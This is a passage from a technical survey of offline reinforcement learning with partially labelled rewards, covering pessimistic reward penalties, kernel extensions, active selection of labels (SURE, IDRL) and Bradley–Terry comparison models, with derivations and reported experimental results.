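PEVI's own penalty cannot replace the penalty in step 2. Suppose a direction has 1,000 unlabelled records and one label, which happens to be too high. Without step 2, the planner copies that error onto all 1,000 records, and PEVI treats the copies as evidence. With λ = 1, the transition width is 0.032, so PEVI subtracts only 0.032β, although the reward could be wrong by as much as 0.71α.

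A simpler method, unlabelled data sharing (UDS), gives every unlabelled record a reward of zero. This never overestimates a reward, but the error does not shrink as the dataset grows. Hu and colleagues show that the average error over all records is the mean true reward of the unlabelled records times N₁/(N₀ + N₁). With N₀ = 1,000 labelled records and N₁ = 9,000 unlabelled records whose mean true reward is 0.5, the average error is 0.45.

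The harm from filling in missing rewards with zeros depends on which features the unlabelled records cover. If both sets cover the features in the same proportions, the zeros shrink every fitted reward to about a tenth. The policies keep their ranking, but PEVI's penalties become ten times larger relative to the rewards. If the unlabelled records come from an expert, the zeros make the expert's behaviour look worthless.

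### Three parts of the loss

Let V̂ be the value that PEVI computes from the pessimistic rewards and π̂ the resulting policy. Adding and subtracting two terms splits its loss exactly:

V(π*; r) − V(π̂; r) = [V(π*; r) − V(π*; r̃)] + [V(π*; r̃) − V̂] + [V̂ − V(π̂; r)].

The first bracket is the reward error under the best policy π*. Since r̃ is at most 2ασ₀ below r, this error is at most 2αW₀(π*), where W₀(π*) is the expected discounted sum of the reward widths σ₀ under π*.

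The second bracket is the planning error. It compares the value of π* with PEVI's estimate under the same rewards r̃, so only transition uncertainty contributes. PEVI's analysis bounds this error by 2βW(π*), where W(π*) is computed from the transition widths.

The last bracket is positive only if the planner overestimates the value of its own policy. PEVI's penalty ensures that V̂ ≤ V(π̂; r̃), and the reward penalty ensures that V(π̂; r̃) ≤ V(π̂; r), so the bracket is never positive. If the planner used unpenalised reward predictions instead of r̃, the bracket could be as large as αW₀(π̂).

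### What unlabelled data can improve

To turn the widths into a rate, Hu and colleagues assume that both datasets cover the best policy in every feature direction, as in the analysis of PEVI. The coverage constant is c₀ for the labelled records and c₁ for the unlabelled ones, and a larger constant means better coverage. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the loss is then at most

(2b/(1−γ)²)·√(d³L₁/(c₀N₀ + c₁N₁)) + (4/(1−γ))·√(d²L₂/(c₀N₀)),

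where b is a constant and L₁ and L₂ are logarithms.

Unlabelled data appear only in the first term, which bounds the planning error. The second term bounds the reward error, which only more or better-placed labels can reduce. As N₁ grows without limit, the transitions become known and the bound approaches that of a linear bandit with rewards up to 1/(1−γ).

Hu and colleagues measure the benefit by dividing this bound by PEVI's bound for the labelled records alone. Ignoring logarithms, the ratio is

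√(c₀N₀/(c₀N₀ + c₁N₁)) + 2(1−γ)/(b√d).

For 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled transitions of equal coverage, the first term is √(1,000/10,000), or about 0.32. The second term is about 0.007 for γ = 0.99, d = 8 and b = 1, so the unlabelled data reduce the bound by about two thirds. If the unlabelled transitions covered the best policy only half as well, the first term would be 0.43. With equal coverage, reducing the first term to 0.1 would take 99,000 unlabelled transitions.

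The second term is the limit that remains with infinite unlabelled data, and it is small partly because PEVI's bound on the transition error is loose. Hu and colleagues point out that no offline method for linear MDPs can have a worst-case loss that grows more slowly than 1/(1−γ)^1.5, whereas PEVI's bound grows like 1/(1−γ)². Missing labels would matter more for a planner that reached the lower bound, because the limit would shrink only like √(1−γ) instead of 1−γ, which at γ = 0.99 is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

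### The penalised reward is not linear

PEVI's regression relies on a target whose mean is linear in the features. The true reward is linear, but subtracting the width and clipping at zero both break linearity. In the three-direction example, with noise-free estimates and α = 1, the pessimistic rewards of the first two directions are 0.390 and 0.244. A linear function with these values would equal 0.448 at the state-action pair halfway between them, with features (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The pessimistic reward there is 0.509, because that pair has a smaller width than the second direction. If PEVI regresses r̃ + γV̂(s′) on the features, part of its error comes from this mismatch, and more data will not remove it.

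The planner can avoid the problem because it already knows r̃ at every pair. It only needs to regress the next state's value V̂(s′), whose mean is linear in φ for any function V̂. If ŵ is the ridge estimate from that regression, the update becomes

Q̂(s,a) = r̃(s,a) + γφ(s,a)ᵀŵ − βσ(s,a),

clipped to the possible range of values. The planning phase in *On Reward-Free RL with Kernel and Neural Function Approximations* (2021) likewise takes the reward as given and estimates only the expected next value. Wang and colleagues already relied on this during exploration, where the reward was itself a multiple of the width.

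The cover of possible value functions now has to account for every possible r̃, which depends on θ̂ and a second d × d Gram matrix. The logarithm of the cover's size is still of order d², so β is still of order d/(1−γ).

### Which reward goes on the records?

The paper by Hu and colleagues is inconsistent about step 3. The text motivates the pointwise penalty r̃. The printed algorithm instead searches the confidence ellipsoid for the parameter θ̃ that gives the lowest planned value, but labels the data with the unpenalised estimate θ̂. The proof in the appendix uses θ̃.

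The three choices can lead to different policies even when there is only one step. Suppose one option has an estimated reward of 0.5, an error bound of 0.05 and a true reward of 0.5, while another has an estimated reward of 0.8, an error bound of 0.5 and a true reward of 0.3.

- **Labels from θ̂:** The planner picks the second option and loses 0.2.
- **Labels from θ̃:** Both options are worth about 0.46 under θ̃, because that makes the better of the two as bad as the ellipsoid allows. The planner faces a tie and may pick the second option.
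- **Labels from r̃:** The scores are 0.45 and 0.30, so the planner picks the first option.

The reward error allows a loss of at most 0.1 here, twice the error bound of the best option, so only r̃ guarantees the result. The published proof does not account for this because one step uses a lemma about the policy PEVI would compute from the true reward, but PDS returns a different policy. The three-part split above avoids this gap by labelling with r̃ throughout.

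### Replacing the width with an ensemble

The experiments use neural networks, for which the width has no simple formula. Hu and colleagues instead train ten reward networks on the labelled data and use the standard deviation of their predictions to measure uncertainty. This measure has no guarantee like the one for the width, since all ten networks can make the same wrong prediction. The pessimistic reward is the lowest of the ten predictions minus k standard deviations, again clipped at zero. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the lowest is already about 1.5 standard deviations below their mean.

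A simple rule sets k. If m₀ is the mean predicted reward on the labelled data and m₁ the mean on the unlabelled data, then

k = 25·max(m₀ − m₁, 0)/|m₀|,

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. With means of 0.8 and 0.6, k is 6.25. When the unlabelled data look at least as good as the labelled data, k is zero and only the minimum over the ten networks remains. Only the unlabelled records receive new rewards, and the planner is implicit Q-learning, an offline method that learns values from actions in the dataset. The tests therefore evaluate the idea of penalising learned rewards, without using the exact algorithm in the theorem.

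### Where PDS wins and loses

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Hu and colleagues used four of them, opening and closing a door and a drawer, and shared data between tasks without the rewards. Hopper and Walker2d are simulated one-legged and two-legged robots that learn to move forward. Their datasets in the rows below contain 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled transitions, from random or expert behaviour. Scores are averages over five runs. The last column shows the same planner's score when every record has its true reward.

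| Data | Zero rewards (UDS) | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, four-task average | 57.2 | 105.5 | 119.1 | 113.0 |
| Hopper, random labelled, expert unlabelled | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Hopper, expert labelled, random unlabelled | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Walker2d, random labelled, expert unlabelled | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |
| Walker2d, expert labelled, random unlabelled | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |

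On Meta-World, almost all of PDS's gain over plain prediction comes from the drawer-opening task, where PDS scored 153.8 and plain prediction scored 102.6. On the other three tasks, the two methods scored within four points of each other, with plain prediction slightly ahead on door opening. Without any shared data, the average score was 52.4.

On Hopper, labelling the unlabelled data with zero rewards works well when the data come from random behaviour. The true rewards are then low, so zeros are nearly correct, and UDS beats PDS by about ten points. Zero labels perform very badly when the unlabelled data come from an expert. In that case PDS beats plain prediction by 7.6 points, but this gap is smaller than either method's standard deviation across runs, which was about 10.

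Two details make the locomotion results harder to interpret. The planner with the true rewards often did much worse than PDS, by 52 points in the second row, so better reward estimates cannot fully explain PDS's high scores. An appendix lists higher PDS scores for two of the same settings, 61.5 instead of 42.7 for Hopper and 77.6 instead of 39.5 for Walker2d. With the higher score, PDS would beat UDS on Hopper too.

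The appendix results help separate the effect of the penalty from that of the ensemble. In the Walker2d setting with random unlabelled data, ten reward networks without a penalty scored 18.9, far below either PDS figure. Tuning also mattered, since plain prediction with a larger network reached 92.3 in the Hopper setting with expert unlabelled data, close to the 93.8 for PDS in that comparison.

In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to reach different goals in a maze. The strongest competitor to PDS was CDS+UDS, which uses estimated values to select data from other goals and sets its rewards to zero. Hu and colleagues assigned trajectories either to the nearest goal or at random. On the "play" dataset, CDS+UDS beat PDS by 40.6 to 40.0 with nearest-goal assignment and by 37.2 to 29.2 with random assignment. On the "diverse" dataset, PDS won by 53.2 to 33.3 with nearest-goal assignment,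 which makes the labelled and unlabelled data differ more, and by 42.5 to 40.7 with random assignment.

### Kernels instead of a fixed list of features

A linear MDP requires a feature map that someone has to choose. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a kernel k(z,z′), a measure of similarity between two state-action pairs that equals the inner product of their features. The number of features can be infinite, because the planner never has to list them. If K₀ contains the similarities between all labelled pairs and k₀(z) those between z and each labelled pair, then

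σ₀(z)² = [k(z,z) − k₀(z)ᵀ(K₀ + λI)⁻¹k₀(z)]/λ.

With the kernel k(z,z′) = φ(z)ᵀφ(z′), this is exactly the earlier width.

The multiplier α then depends on the log-determinant of K₀/λ + I instead of d log N₀. For the squared exponential kernel, which treats nearby pairs as similar, this log-determinant grows only like a power of log N₀. Lai and colleagues also show that the squared width of a pair is at most twice the amount by which adding the pair to the data would increase the log-determinant. This is one step of the elliptical potential lemma, applied to a point outside the data.

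Their algorithm labels the data with the pointwise penalised reward, which removes the inconsistency in PDS. It works with episodes of H steps and splits the data as described for PEVI. Instead of linear transitions, they assume that the reward plus the expected next value is always a function of bounded size in the space that the kernel defines. This assumption covers the true reward but not the penalised one. Their proof still relies on regressing the penalised reward together with the next value, so it needs the same repair as PDS.

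For d features and N₀ labelled and N₁ unlabelled trajectories, they state a loss of order H√(d/N₀) + H^{5/2}√(d/N₁). This requires the data to cover every feature direction, and they treat the smallest eigenvalue as a constant. For features of length at most 1, that eigenvalue is at most 1/d, so both terms contain at least another factor of √d. The second term, the planning error, is then of order dH^{5/2}/√N₁, the same rate as for PEVI with data splitting.

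This coverage condition can never hold with infinitely many features, because the squared components of a feature vector have a finite sum and so cannot all stay above the same positive number. Lai and colleagues prove this and use a simulation to check the rate they would expect if the condition held. The simulated values closely fit a curve with errors proportional to 1/√N₀ and 1/√N₁, although the fit had three free constants. With up to 500 unlabelled trajectories in CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the kernel generally did better than linear, quadratic and cubic features, and its lead was clearest with fewer than 100.

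### Being pessimistic only about the reward

With enough unlabelled data, a planner may not need a transition penalty. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease in which an implanted device sends electrical pulses to the brain. The device records brain signals every second but receives a score for slowness of movement only every two minutes, and it has little computing power. The paper's method, semi-pessimistic pseudo-labelling (SPL), labels the records with a lower bound on the reward and then runs an ordinary planner.

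Without the transition penalty, V̂ can exceed the true value of π̂, so the last bracket of the three-part split can be positive. Its size depends on the transition error along the planner's own path, which could lead anywhere. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume what they call semi-coverage. The labelled data must cover the best policy, and all the data together must cover every policy. In exchange, they do not need a linear MDP or the multiplier β. For a planner that fits a transition model, their bound on the expected loss is

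2η/(1−γ)² + (c/(1−γ)²)·[√B₀·e_r + (γ/(1−γ))·√B·e_P].

Here e_r is the root-mean-square gap between the pessimistic and true rewards on the labelled data, and e_P is the error of the transition model on all the data. B₀ measures how well the labelled data cover the best policy, B measures how well the full dataset covers the worst-covered policy, and c is a constant. With infinite unlabelled data, e_P vanishes and the reward error remains, as in PDS, but the reward error is multiplied by 1/(1−γ)² instead of the 1/(1−γ) in PDS.

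The term with η comes from a weaker requirement on the reward bound, which allows the pessimistic reward at each pair, considered separately, to exceed the true reward with probability η. For γ = 0.99, η has to be at most 0.00005 to keep this term below 1. Such a small η is workable because it only raises the multiplier from about 2 standard errors, for η = 0.05, to about 4.

A more serious difficulty is that the planner tends to select overestimated rewards, as in the example of the fifty one-trial options. The term with η is large enough for a policy chosen without looking at the data, but too small for a planner that selects the highest score. The problem is milder when the regression has only a few parameters, because errors at different pairs then tend to be correlated. The multiplier α avoids the problem completely because its bound holds at all pairs at once.

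SPL also uses unlabelled data to tighten the reward estimate, which seems to contradict the principle behind PDS. It first fits a random forest to the labelled rewards. One linear regression then fits the forest's predictions on the unlabelled data, another fits the forest's errors on the labelled data, and the sum of the two is the reward estimate. The estimate becomes more precise when the forest captures patterns in the reward that the linear features miss. If the expected reward is exactly linear, there are no such patterns, so the condition in SPL's lemma fails and the reward uncertainty again depends only on the labels.

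For the brain-stimulation test, Zhu and colleagues fitted simulators to one patient's data and generated 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations under random stimulation. Over 200 repetitions, the average total reward was −1,124 for SPL, −1,142 for PDS, −1,166 for plain prediction and −1,205 for UDS. Ignoring the unlabelled data gave −1,198, or −1,179 with a reward penalty, so UDS, which labels these data with the lowest reward, did worse than discarding them.

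This test suits SPL in two ways. Random stimulation makes it likely that the data cover every policy, and the simulated rewards came from a random forest, the same kind of model SPL uses in its first step. Zhu and colleagues also tried a version that adds a transition penalty and needs the data to cover only the best policy. In their simulations, SPL did better when the unlabelled data came from nearly random behaviour, and the two-penalty version did better when it was nearly optimal.

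## Choosing which rewards to label

PDS takes the labelled records as given. In many projects no record has a reward yet, and the planner has to choose which ones to label. Zhang and colleagues study this case, with a fixed dataset of transitions without rewards and a budget of B labels. Their method, successor-guided uncertainty reduction (SURE), collects labels in rounds. In each round it fits the pessimistic reward to all the labels collected so far, plans with that reward as in PDS, and uses the resulting policy to choose which records to label next.

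Language-model training has a similar problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) uses a budget to obtain correct answers for some prompts and labels the others by aggregating the model's own responses.

### Which part of the loss depends on the labels

Let σ be the reward width computed from the labelled records, and let E* denote the average over the occupancy of the best policy π*. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, Zhang and colleagues bound the planner's loss after any number of labels by

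Γ + (2α/(1−γ))·√(E*[σ²]).

The proof uses the three-part split from PDS. It then replaces the average width with the square root of the average squared width, which is at least as large and easier to minimise.

The term Γ, which covers planning error, is 2β/(1−γ) times the largest transition width in the dataset. That width depends only on the features of the recorded transitions, labeled or not, so labeling more rewards cannot change Γ. The multiplier α depends on the number of labels but not on which transitions receive them. The choice of which rewards to label therefore affects only E*[σ²].

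PEVI's guarantee involves the average transition width under the best policy for the pessimistic reward, and this policy changes as labels arrive. To remove that dependence, Zhang and colleagues replace the average with a maximum over the dataset, which is the maximum in Γ. They argue informally that pessimism keeps the learned policy close to the data. But the average is over a different policy, which is optimal for the pessimistic reward in the true environment and may reach parts of the environment that the data don't cover.

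The replacement is valid if every feature vector that this policy visits lies in the convex hull of the data features and their negatives. Such a vector is a sum Σᵢcᵢφᵢ of data features with Σᵢ|cᵢ| ≤ 1. The width is a norm, so by the triangle inequality the vector's width is at most the largest width in the dataset.

Vectors outside the hull of the recorded feature vectors can have larger widths than any in the dataset. Suppose λ = 1 and the dataset has 999 records of one unit vector and none in an orthogonal direction. The largest width in the dataset is then 0.032, but a policy that visits the unit vector in the second direction reaches a width of 1. Widths can also be larger in a direction the dataset covers, since a visited vector ten times as long as the recorded ones has ten times their width.

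We can fix this by replacing the maximum with the average transition width under π*, which requires no condition on the hull. This works because the three-part split compares PEVI's value directly with that of π*, and π* depends on the true reward, not on the labels. The new Γ may be larger, but it still does not depend on the labels.

### The value of one more label

Suppose first that we know how much weight each pair should get. Call this weighting the reference measure μ, and let Σ be the average of φφᵀ under it. The average squared width is then tr(ΣΛ⁻¹). A label at a pair with features φ changes Λ to Λ + φφᵀ, and the rank-one inverse formula, also called the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives

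(Λ + φφᵀ)⁻¹ = Λ⁻¹ − Λ⁻¹φφᵀΛ⁻¹/(1 + σ²).

Multiplying by Σ and taking the trace shows that the label reduces the average squared width by exactly

gain = φᵀΛ⁻¹ΣΛ⁻¹φ/(1 + σ²).

Like the width, the gain does not depend on the observed rewards.

In the three-direction example with λ = 1, a direction with weight p and diagonal entry Λᵢ has gain p/(Λᵢ(Λᵢ + 1)). The best policy always chooses the second direction, so its occupancy puts all the weight on that direction.

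| Direction | Entry of Λ | Gain, equal weights | Gain, best policy's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 91 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| Second | 11 | 0.0025 | 0.0076 |
| Third | 1 | 0.167 | 0 |

A label in the third direction has no value for the best policy, although that direction is by far the most uncertain. However, even a small weight can change which direction to label. If the third direction has just 2% of the second's weight, its first label has a larger gain than the second's.

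*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies a related rule outside reinforcement learning, which minimises the total variance over a list of prediction targets. This is the exact-gain rule with equal weights on the targets. In tests with Gaussian processes, it reduced uncertainty about the targets faster than sampling the most uncertain point did, and the advantage grew as the targets took up a smaller part of the domain.

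### How fast the uncertainty falls

For a fixed reference measure ν on the dataset, Zhang and colleagues prove that always labeling the candidate with the largest gain brings the average squared width F down to at most 2r/B after B labels, where r is the rank of Σ. The largest gain is at least the average gain under ν. With λ ≥ 1, no squared width exceeds 1, so the denominator of the gain is at most 2. The average gain is therefore at least half of tr(ΣΛ⁻¹ΣΛ⁻¹), and this trace is at least F²/r by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each label then lowers F by at least F²/(2r) and raises 1/F by at least 1/(2r), so F ≤ 2r/B after B labels.

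This bounds the average under ν, while the planner's loss depends on the average under π*. The coverage factor κ connects them. It is the smallest number c ≥ 1 for which cΣ − Σ* has no negative eigenvalue, where Σ* is the average of φφᵀ under π*. The reward part of the loss is then at most

(2α/(1−γ))·√(2κr/B).

If the best policy always uses a direction that makes up a tenth of ν, κ is 10. If it uses a direction absent from ν, κ is infinite. If that direction is also absent from the whole dataset, no choice of labels can help. Hübotter and colleagues call the corresponding quantity irreducible uncertainty, the variance that would remain at a target if the learner knew the function everywhere it can sample.

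If the planner instead always labels the most uncertain point, the elliptical potential lemma limits every squared width in the pool, as it did for linear bandits. For d = r = 8, λ = 1 and 1,000 labels, this limit is 0.077, compared with 0.016 for the exact-gain rule. But the 0.077 limit holds at each point separately, so it doesn't have to be multiplied by κ when the best policy stays within the pool. Labeling the most uncertain point therefore has the better guarantee once κ exceeds about 4.8. It also doesn't require guessing which pairs a good policy visits.

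Neither bound is informative at small budgets. With r = 8 and B = 12 labels, 2r/B is 1.33, but squared widths never exceed 1. For γ = 0.99 and α = κ = 1, the reward part of the bound falls to 5% of the largest possible return only after 25,600 labels.

### When each point can have only one label

The proof of the 2r/B rate has a gap. It compares the gain of the best remaining candidate with the average gain over all of ν, including points already labeled. SURE never labels a transition twice, so the best remaining gain may be smaller than this average.

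Suppose that λ = 1, one point in the first direction has 90% of the weight, and many points in the second direction share the other 10%. The exact-gain rule labels the single point first, which reduces its squared width to 1/2. No later label can reduce it, so the average squared width stays above 0.45. The rank is 2, so the claimed bound is 4/B, which is below 0.45 from the ninth label on and goes to zero.

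The theorem is correct if the planner can get repeated labels for the same point, each with independent noise, or if the dataset contains enough copies of each point. Singh and Xie (2018) use such copies in *Approximation Algorithms for D-optimal Design* to turn a design problem with repetitions into one without them.

For a dataset without copies, the damage is limited if no single point has much weight. Let w be the largest weight of any point. The matrices φφᵀ of the labelled points sum to at most Λ, so these points contribute at most wF to the average of the gain's numerator. While F is at least 2rw, the remaining candidates therefore provide at least half the decrease that the proof needs, and

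F ≤ max{4r/B, 2rw}.

With equal weights on all points, this is 4r/B, and the gap contributes only a factor of 2. In the counterexample, w is 0.9 and the corrected bound is uninformative.

These rates do not bound the gap between the greedy choice and the best set of B labels. When Σ is a multiple of the identity, finding the best set is the problem of regularised A-optimal design. Li (2025), in *Strong Formulations and Algorithms for Regularized A-optimal Design*, proves that this problem is NP-hard if each point can be chosen only once. With fewer labels than features, greedy selection gives a trace of Λ⁻¹ at most (d−1)/(d−B) times the minimum, which is 1.75 times for four labels and eight features. For larger budgets, Li analyses a backward version that starts with every point and removes them one at a time. With 4,096 candidates, eight features and 132 labels, the backward version is guaranteed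 only to give a trace at most 33 times the minimum.

*Approximate Supermodularity Bounds for Experimental Design* (2017) gives a performance guarantee for greedy selection that improves as the signal-to-noise ratio of the experiments falls, approaching the classical factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

### Reachability times uncertainty

The best policy's occupancy is unknown, so SURE needs a substitute. It takes the K transitions with the highest estimated action-values as temporary targets and looks for pairs from which the current policy reaches them. For this it uses successor features, the discounted total of the features that a policy π will encounter from a given pair onwards:

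ψ(s,a) = E_π[Σₜ γᵗφ(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a].

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced successor features as a generalisation of Dayan's successor representation. They separate the dynamics from the reward, since the action-value of a linear reward is ψᵀθ. In a linear MDP, the expected next feature vector under π is Mφ for some d × d matrix M, so ψ = (I − γM)⁻¹φ. The planner can estimate M by ridge regression on all the transitions, without any rewards.

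A candidate's reachability is the average of ψᵀφ′ over the targets' feature vectors φ′. With one-hot features, ψᵀφ′ is the expected discounted number of visits to the target. At γ = 0.99, a candidate that leads to a single visit 50 steps later has ψᵀφ′ ≈ 0.6.

SURE sets negative reachabilities to zero and scales the rest to sum to 1 over the unlabelled transitions. In the experiments, this distribution gets 90% of the weight and the distribution of the data gets 10%. Call the mixture ρ. The 10% ensures that ρ covers every direction in the data, with a κ at most ten times that of the data distribution. SURE then labels the transition with the largest score

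ρσ²/(1 + σ²).

Zhang and colleagues use this score instead of the exact gain to save computation, but the saving is small. Both rules take about d² operations per candidate, and forming the matrices for the exact gain adds a single step of order d³. With eight features, that step takes 512 operations, while scoring 4,096 candidates takes about 262,000.

The score also distributes labels differently from the exact gain. With one-hot features, the exact gain is pσ⁴/(1 + σ²), so the score lacks a factor of σ². Over many labels, the entries of Λ become roughly proportional to the square roots of the weights under the exact gain, and to the weights themselves under the score. If two directions have 90% and 10% of the weight, the ratio of labels is about 3 to 1 under the exact gain and 9 to 1 under the score. For the same number of labels, the average squared width is then 25% higher with the score.

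A bad starting set can make the difference much larger. In the three-direction example, assume noise-free estimates and a multiplier of 1, as in the background section, and equal numbers of unlabelled transitions in each direction of the pool. The planner won't choose the second direction until that direction has more labels. But all of SURE's targets are in the first direction, because it has the highest pessimistic reward. For a one-step problem, ψ equals φ, and ρ gives 93.3% of the weight to the first direction and 3.3% to each of the other two.

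| Selection rule | Labels until the planner switches |
|---|---|
| Exact gain, best policy's weights | 18 |
| Most uncertain point | about 45 |
| Uniform choice | about 60 |
| Exact gain, weights ρ | about 200 |
| SURE score | about 2,240 |

Pessimistic rewards tend to be highest where there are already many labels, so the targets lead to more labels in the same place. These labels also raise the first direction's pessimistic reward, so the second direction needs even more labels to overtake it. SURE begins with a batch of uniformly chosen labels, which makes such an uneven start unlikely. Still, the example shows that choosing labels by SURE's score can do worse than choosing them uniformly. The proved rate does not rule this out, because it applies to the exact gain with a fixed reference measure, whereas SURE uses a different score and recomputes ρ in every round.

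### Comparing policies instead of estimating rewards

Some uncertainty along the best policy's path does not affect which policy the planner should choose. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Both routes that could be optimal include the cherry but not the pear, so the robot only has to ask about the apple and the corn. A rule that minimises squared width under the best policy would also request a label for the cherry.

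Their method, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), samples plausible reward functions and finds a good policy for each. It then takes the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain and asks the question that reduces this uncertainty most. In the linear case, let v be the difference between the expected discounted feature totals of the two policies. A label reduces vᵀΛ⁻¹v by

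(vᵀΛ⁻¹φ)²/(1 + σ²),

which is the exact gain with Σ = vvᵀ. Features that both policies visit equally often cancel in v. For a policy that picks the first direction and one that picks the second, the third direction has no gain, and a label in the second is worth 63 times as much as one in the first.

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions about short clips of behaviour, IDRL's policy for the swimming robot had a return 2.4 below that of a policy trained on the true reward. The gap was 11.8 when clips were chosen uniformly and 13.3 when the question was always about the clip with the most uncertain reward. IDRL learned the parts of the reward that mattered for choosing a policy, though not necessarily a more accurate reward overall. Each run took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler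 methods. A neural-network version did better than uniform choice on average over a set of standard control tasks, but worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

### What happens if labels are not kept

SURE builds on reinforcement learning from limited feedback (RLLF), which Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) formulated in *Which Rewards Matter?* In that paper, the planner uses the true reward in the labelled states, fills in the rest as UDS does, and runs ordinary Q-learning. Because it does not fit a reward model, a label provides no information about the rewards of similar states.

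How well the simple selection rules worked depended heavily on the task. In TwoRooms, where a narrow doorway connects two rooms, choosing half the states uniformly at random gave an average return of 0.7 out of 1. Rules that favoured frequently visited states reached only 0.2, because the data rarely included the doorway. In CliffWalk, where falling off a cliff carries a large penalty, uniform choice did worse. With 30% of the states labelled, it led to a return of −1,275, compared with −93 for choosing states that the current policy visits.

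Chaudhari and colleagues also considered a planner that can measure the true return of trial policies before it commits to a set of labels. Finding the best 25 of 50 states by exhaustive search would take about 10¹⁴ measurements. Repeatedly adding the state that most improves the return takes at most 1,250 measurements and came close to the optimum. The best sets contained states on high-return paths, nearby states from which the agent could recover after a slip, and states with penalties. SURE's reachability term follows from the first two patterns. The guided rule from Chaudhari and colleagues looks only one step back from the most valuable state, whereas successor features cover many steps.

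### Experiments with SURE

Zhang and colleagues first tested SURE on finite linear MDPs with eight known features, where the assumptions hold exactly. Each pool had 4,096 transitions from a policy that explored little, and all methods started with the same four random labels. The table gives the total number of labels needed to reach 80%, 90% and 95% of the return with full labelling, averaged over 30 runs.

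| States | SURE | Exact gain | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 / 12 / 12 | 8 / 12 / 12 | 20 / 20 / 36 |
| 48 | 8 / 12 / 12 | 8 / 12 / 12 | 12 / 68 / 132 |

SURE and the exact gain needed the same number of labels at every level, so the missing factor of σ² did no visible harm. All the counts are multiples of four, which suggests that the test could not detect differences of fewer than four labels. The test also did not include the most-uncertain-point rule, so the advantage over uniform choice may come mostly from covering the eight feature directions quickly and only slightly from reachability.

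The other tests used learned features, so a linear model was unlikely to be exact. The tasks were TwoRooms, two larger mazes and HalfCheetah, with between 15,000 and 4 million transitions. Planning used implicit Q-learning with neural networks, and SURE collected labels in batches of 64. The following table gives the percentage of states that each method had to label to reach 95% of the full-feedback return, averaged over 50 runs.

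| Selection rule | Medium maze | Large maze | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| IDRL, adapted to fixed data | 0.32 | 0.64 | 6.18 |
| Reachability only | 1.46 | 2.51 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty only | 1.96 | 2.79 | 2.49 |
| RLLF's guided rule | 1.74 | 3.28 | 6.64 |
| Uniform | 2.25 | 2.88 | 7.06 |

In the large maze, SURE needed roughly 6,000 labels, compared with about 115,000 for uniform choice. In TwoRooms, it needed labels for 3.17% of the states, or about 475 labels. At the 95% level, SURE used less feedback than every other method in all four tasks.

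In the large maze, labelling the most uncertain transitions barely improved on choosing transitions uniformly at random, despite the guarantee from the elliptical potential lemma, presumably because most of the uncertainty was far from any useful path. On HalfCheetah, uncertainty mattered more than reachability, but the methods differed noticeably only at high returns. To reach 80% of the full-feedback return, SURE needed labels for 0.30% of the states and uniform choice needed 0.36%.

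IDRL was the closest competitor in both mazes but did poorly on HalfCheetah, as it had in the 2021 tests. Zhang and colleagues had to replace its trial runs in the environment with estimates from the fixed dataset, and attribute the poor result to unreliable return estimates in this higher-dimensional task.

To see why both factors help, Zhang and colleagues mapped the benefit of new labels across a maze for two starting sets. When the starting labels were spread out, the most useful new labels were along the corridor to the goal, where reachability was high. When the starting labels were clustered, the most useful new labels were in unexplored areas, where the uncertainty factor was high. SURE's score overlapped well with the useful areas in both cases. The three-direction example goes wrong when the starting labels are clustered, but two maps are too few to show how often clustering causes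 this problem.

SURE's advantage over uniform choice did not depend on the planner. With conservative Q-learning (CQL), which deliberately keeps its value estimates low, SURE reached 90% of the full-feedback return in the medium maze with 0.16% of the states labeled, compared with 2.00% for uniform choice. With TD3+BC, which stays close to the recorded actions and does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, the figures were 0.14% and 1.92%. On HalfCheetah, SURE needed between a fifth and a quarter as much feedback as uniform choice with either planner.

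Increasing the initial random batch from 64 to 400 labels raised SURE's requirement only slightly, from 0.060% to 0.067% in the large maze at the 80% level. SURE's main drawback is the computation needed to plan again after every batch. In the large maze, it used about 20 times as much computation as uniform choice but needed 30 times fewer labels to reach 90% of the full-feedback return. The extra computation is worthwhile when a label requires a laboratory experiment or an expert's time, but not when labels are nearly free.

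## Rewards learned from comparisons

So far, each label has applied to a single outcome. People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to score either one, and developers usually fit reward models for language models to such comparisons. A comparison gives information only about the difference between two rewards, which changes the Gram matrix, the width, and what a pessimistic planner can subtract.

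### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model of a comparison goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If two outcomes have rewards r₁ and r₀, the judge prefers the first with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₀))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The judge's consistency therefore sets the unit of reward. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

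When rewards are linear, r₁ − r₀ equals xᵀθ, where x = φ₁ − φ₀ is the difference between the two feature vectors. The learner picks the θ that makes the judge's answers most probable, which is the maximum likelihood estimate. Its precision depends on how sharply the log-likelihood curves around its peak, and the matrix of second derivatives is

−Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ.

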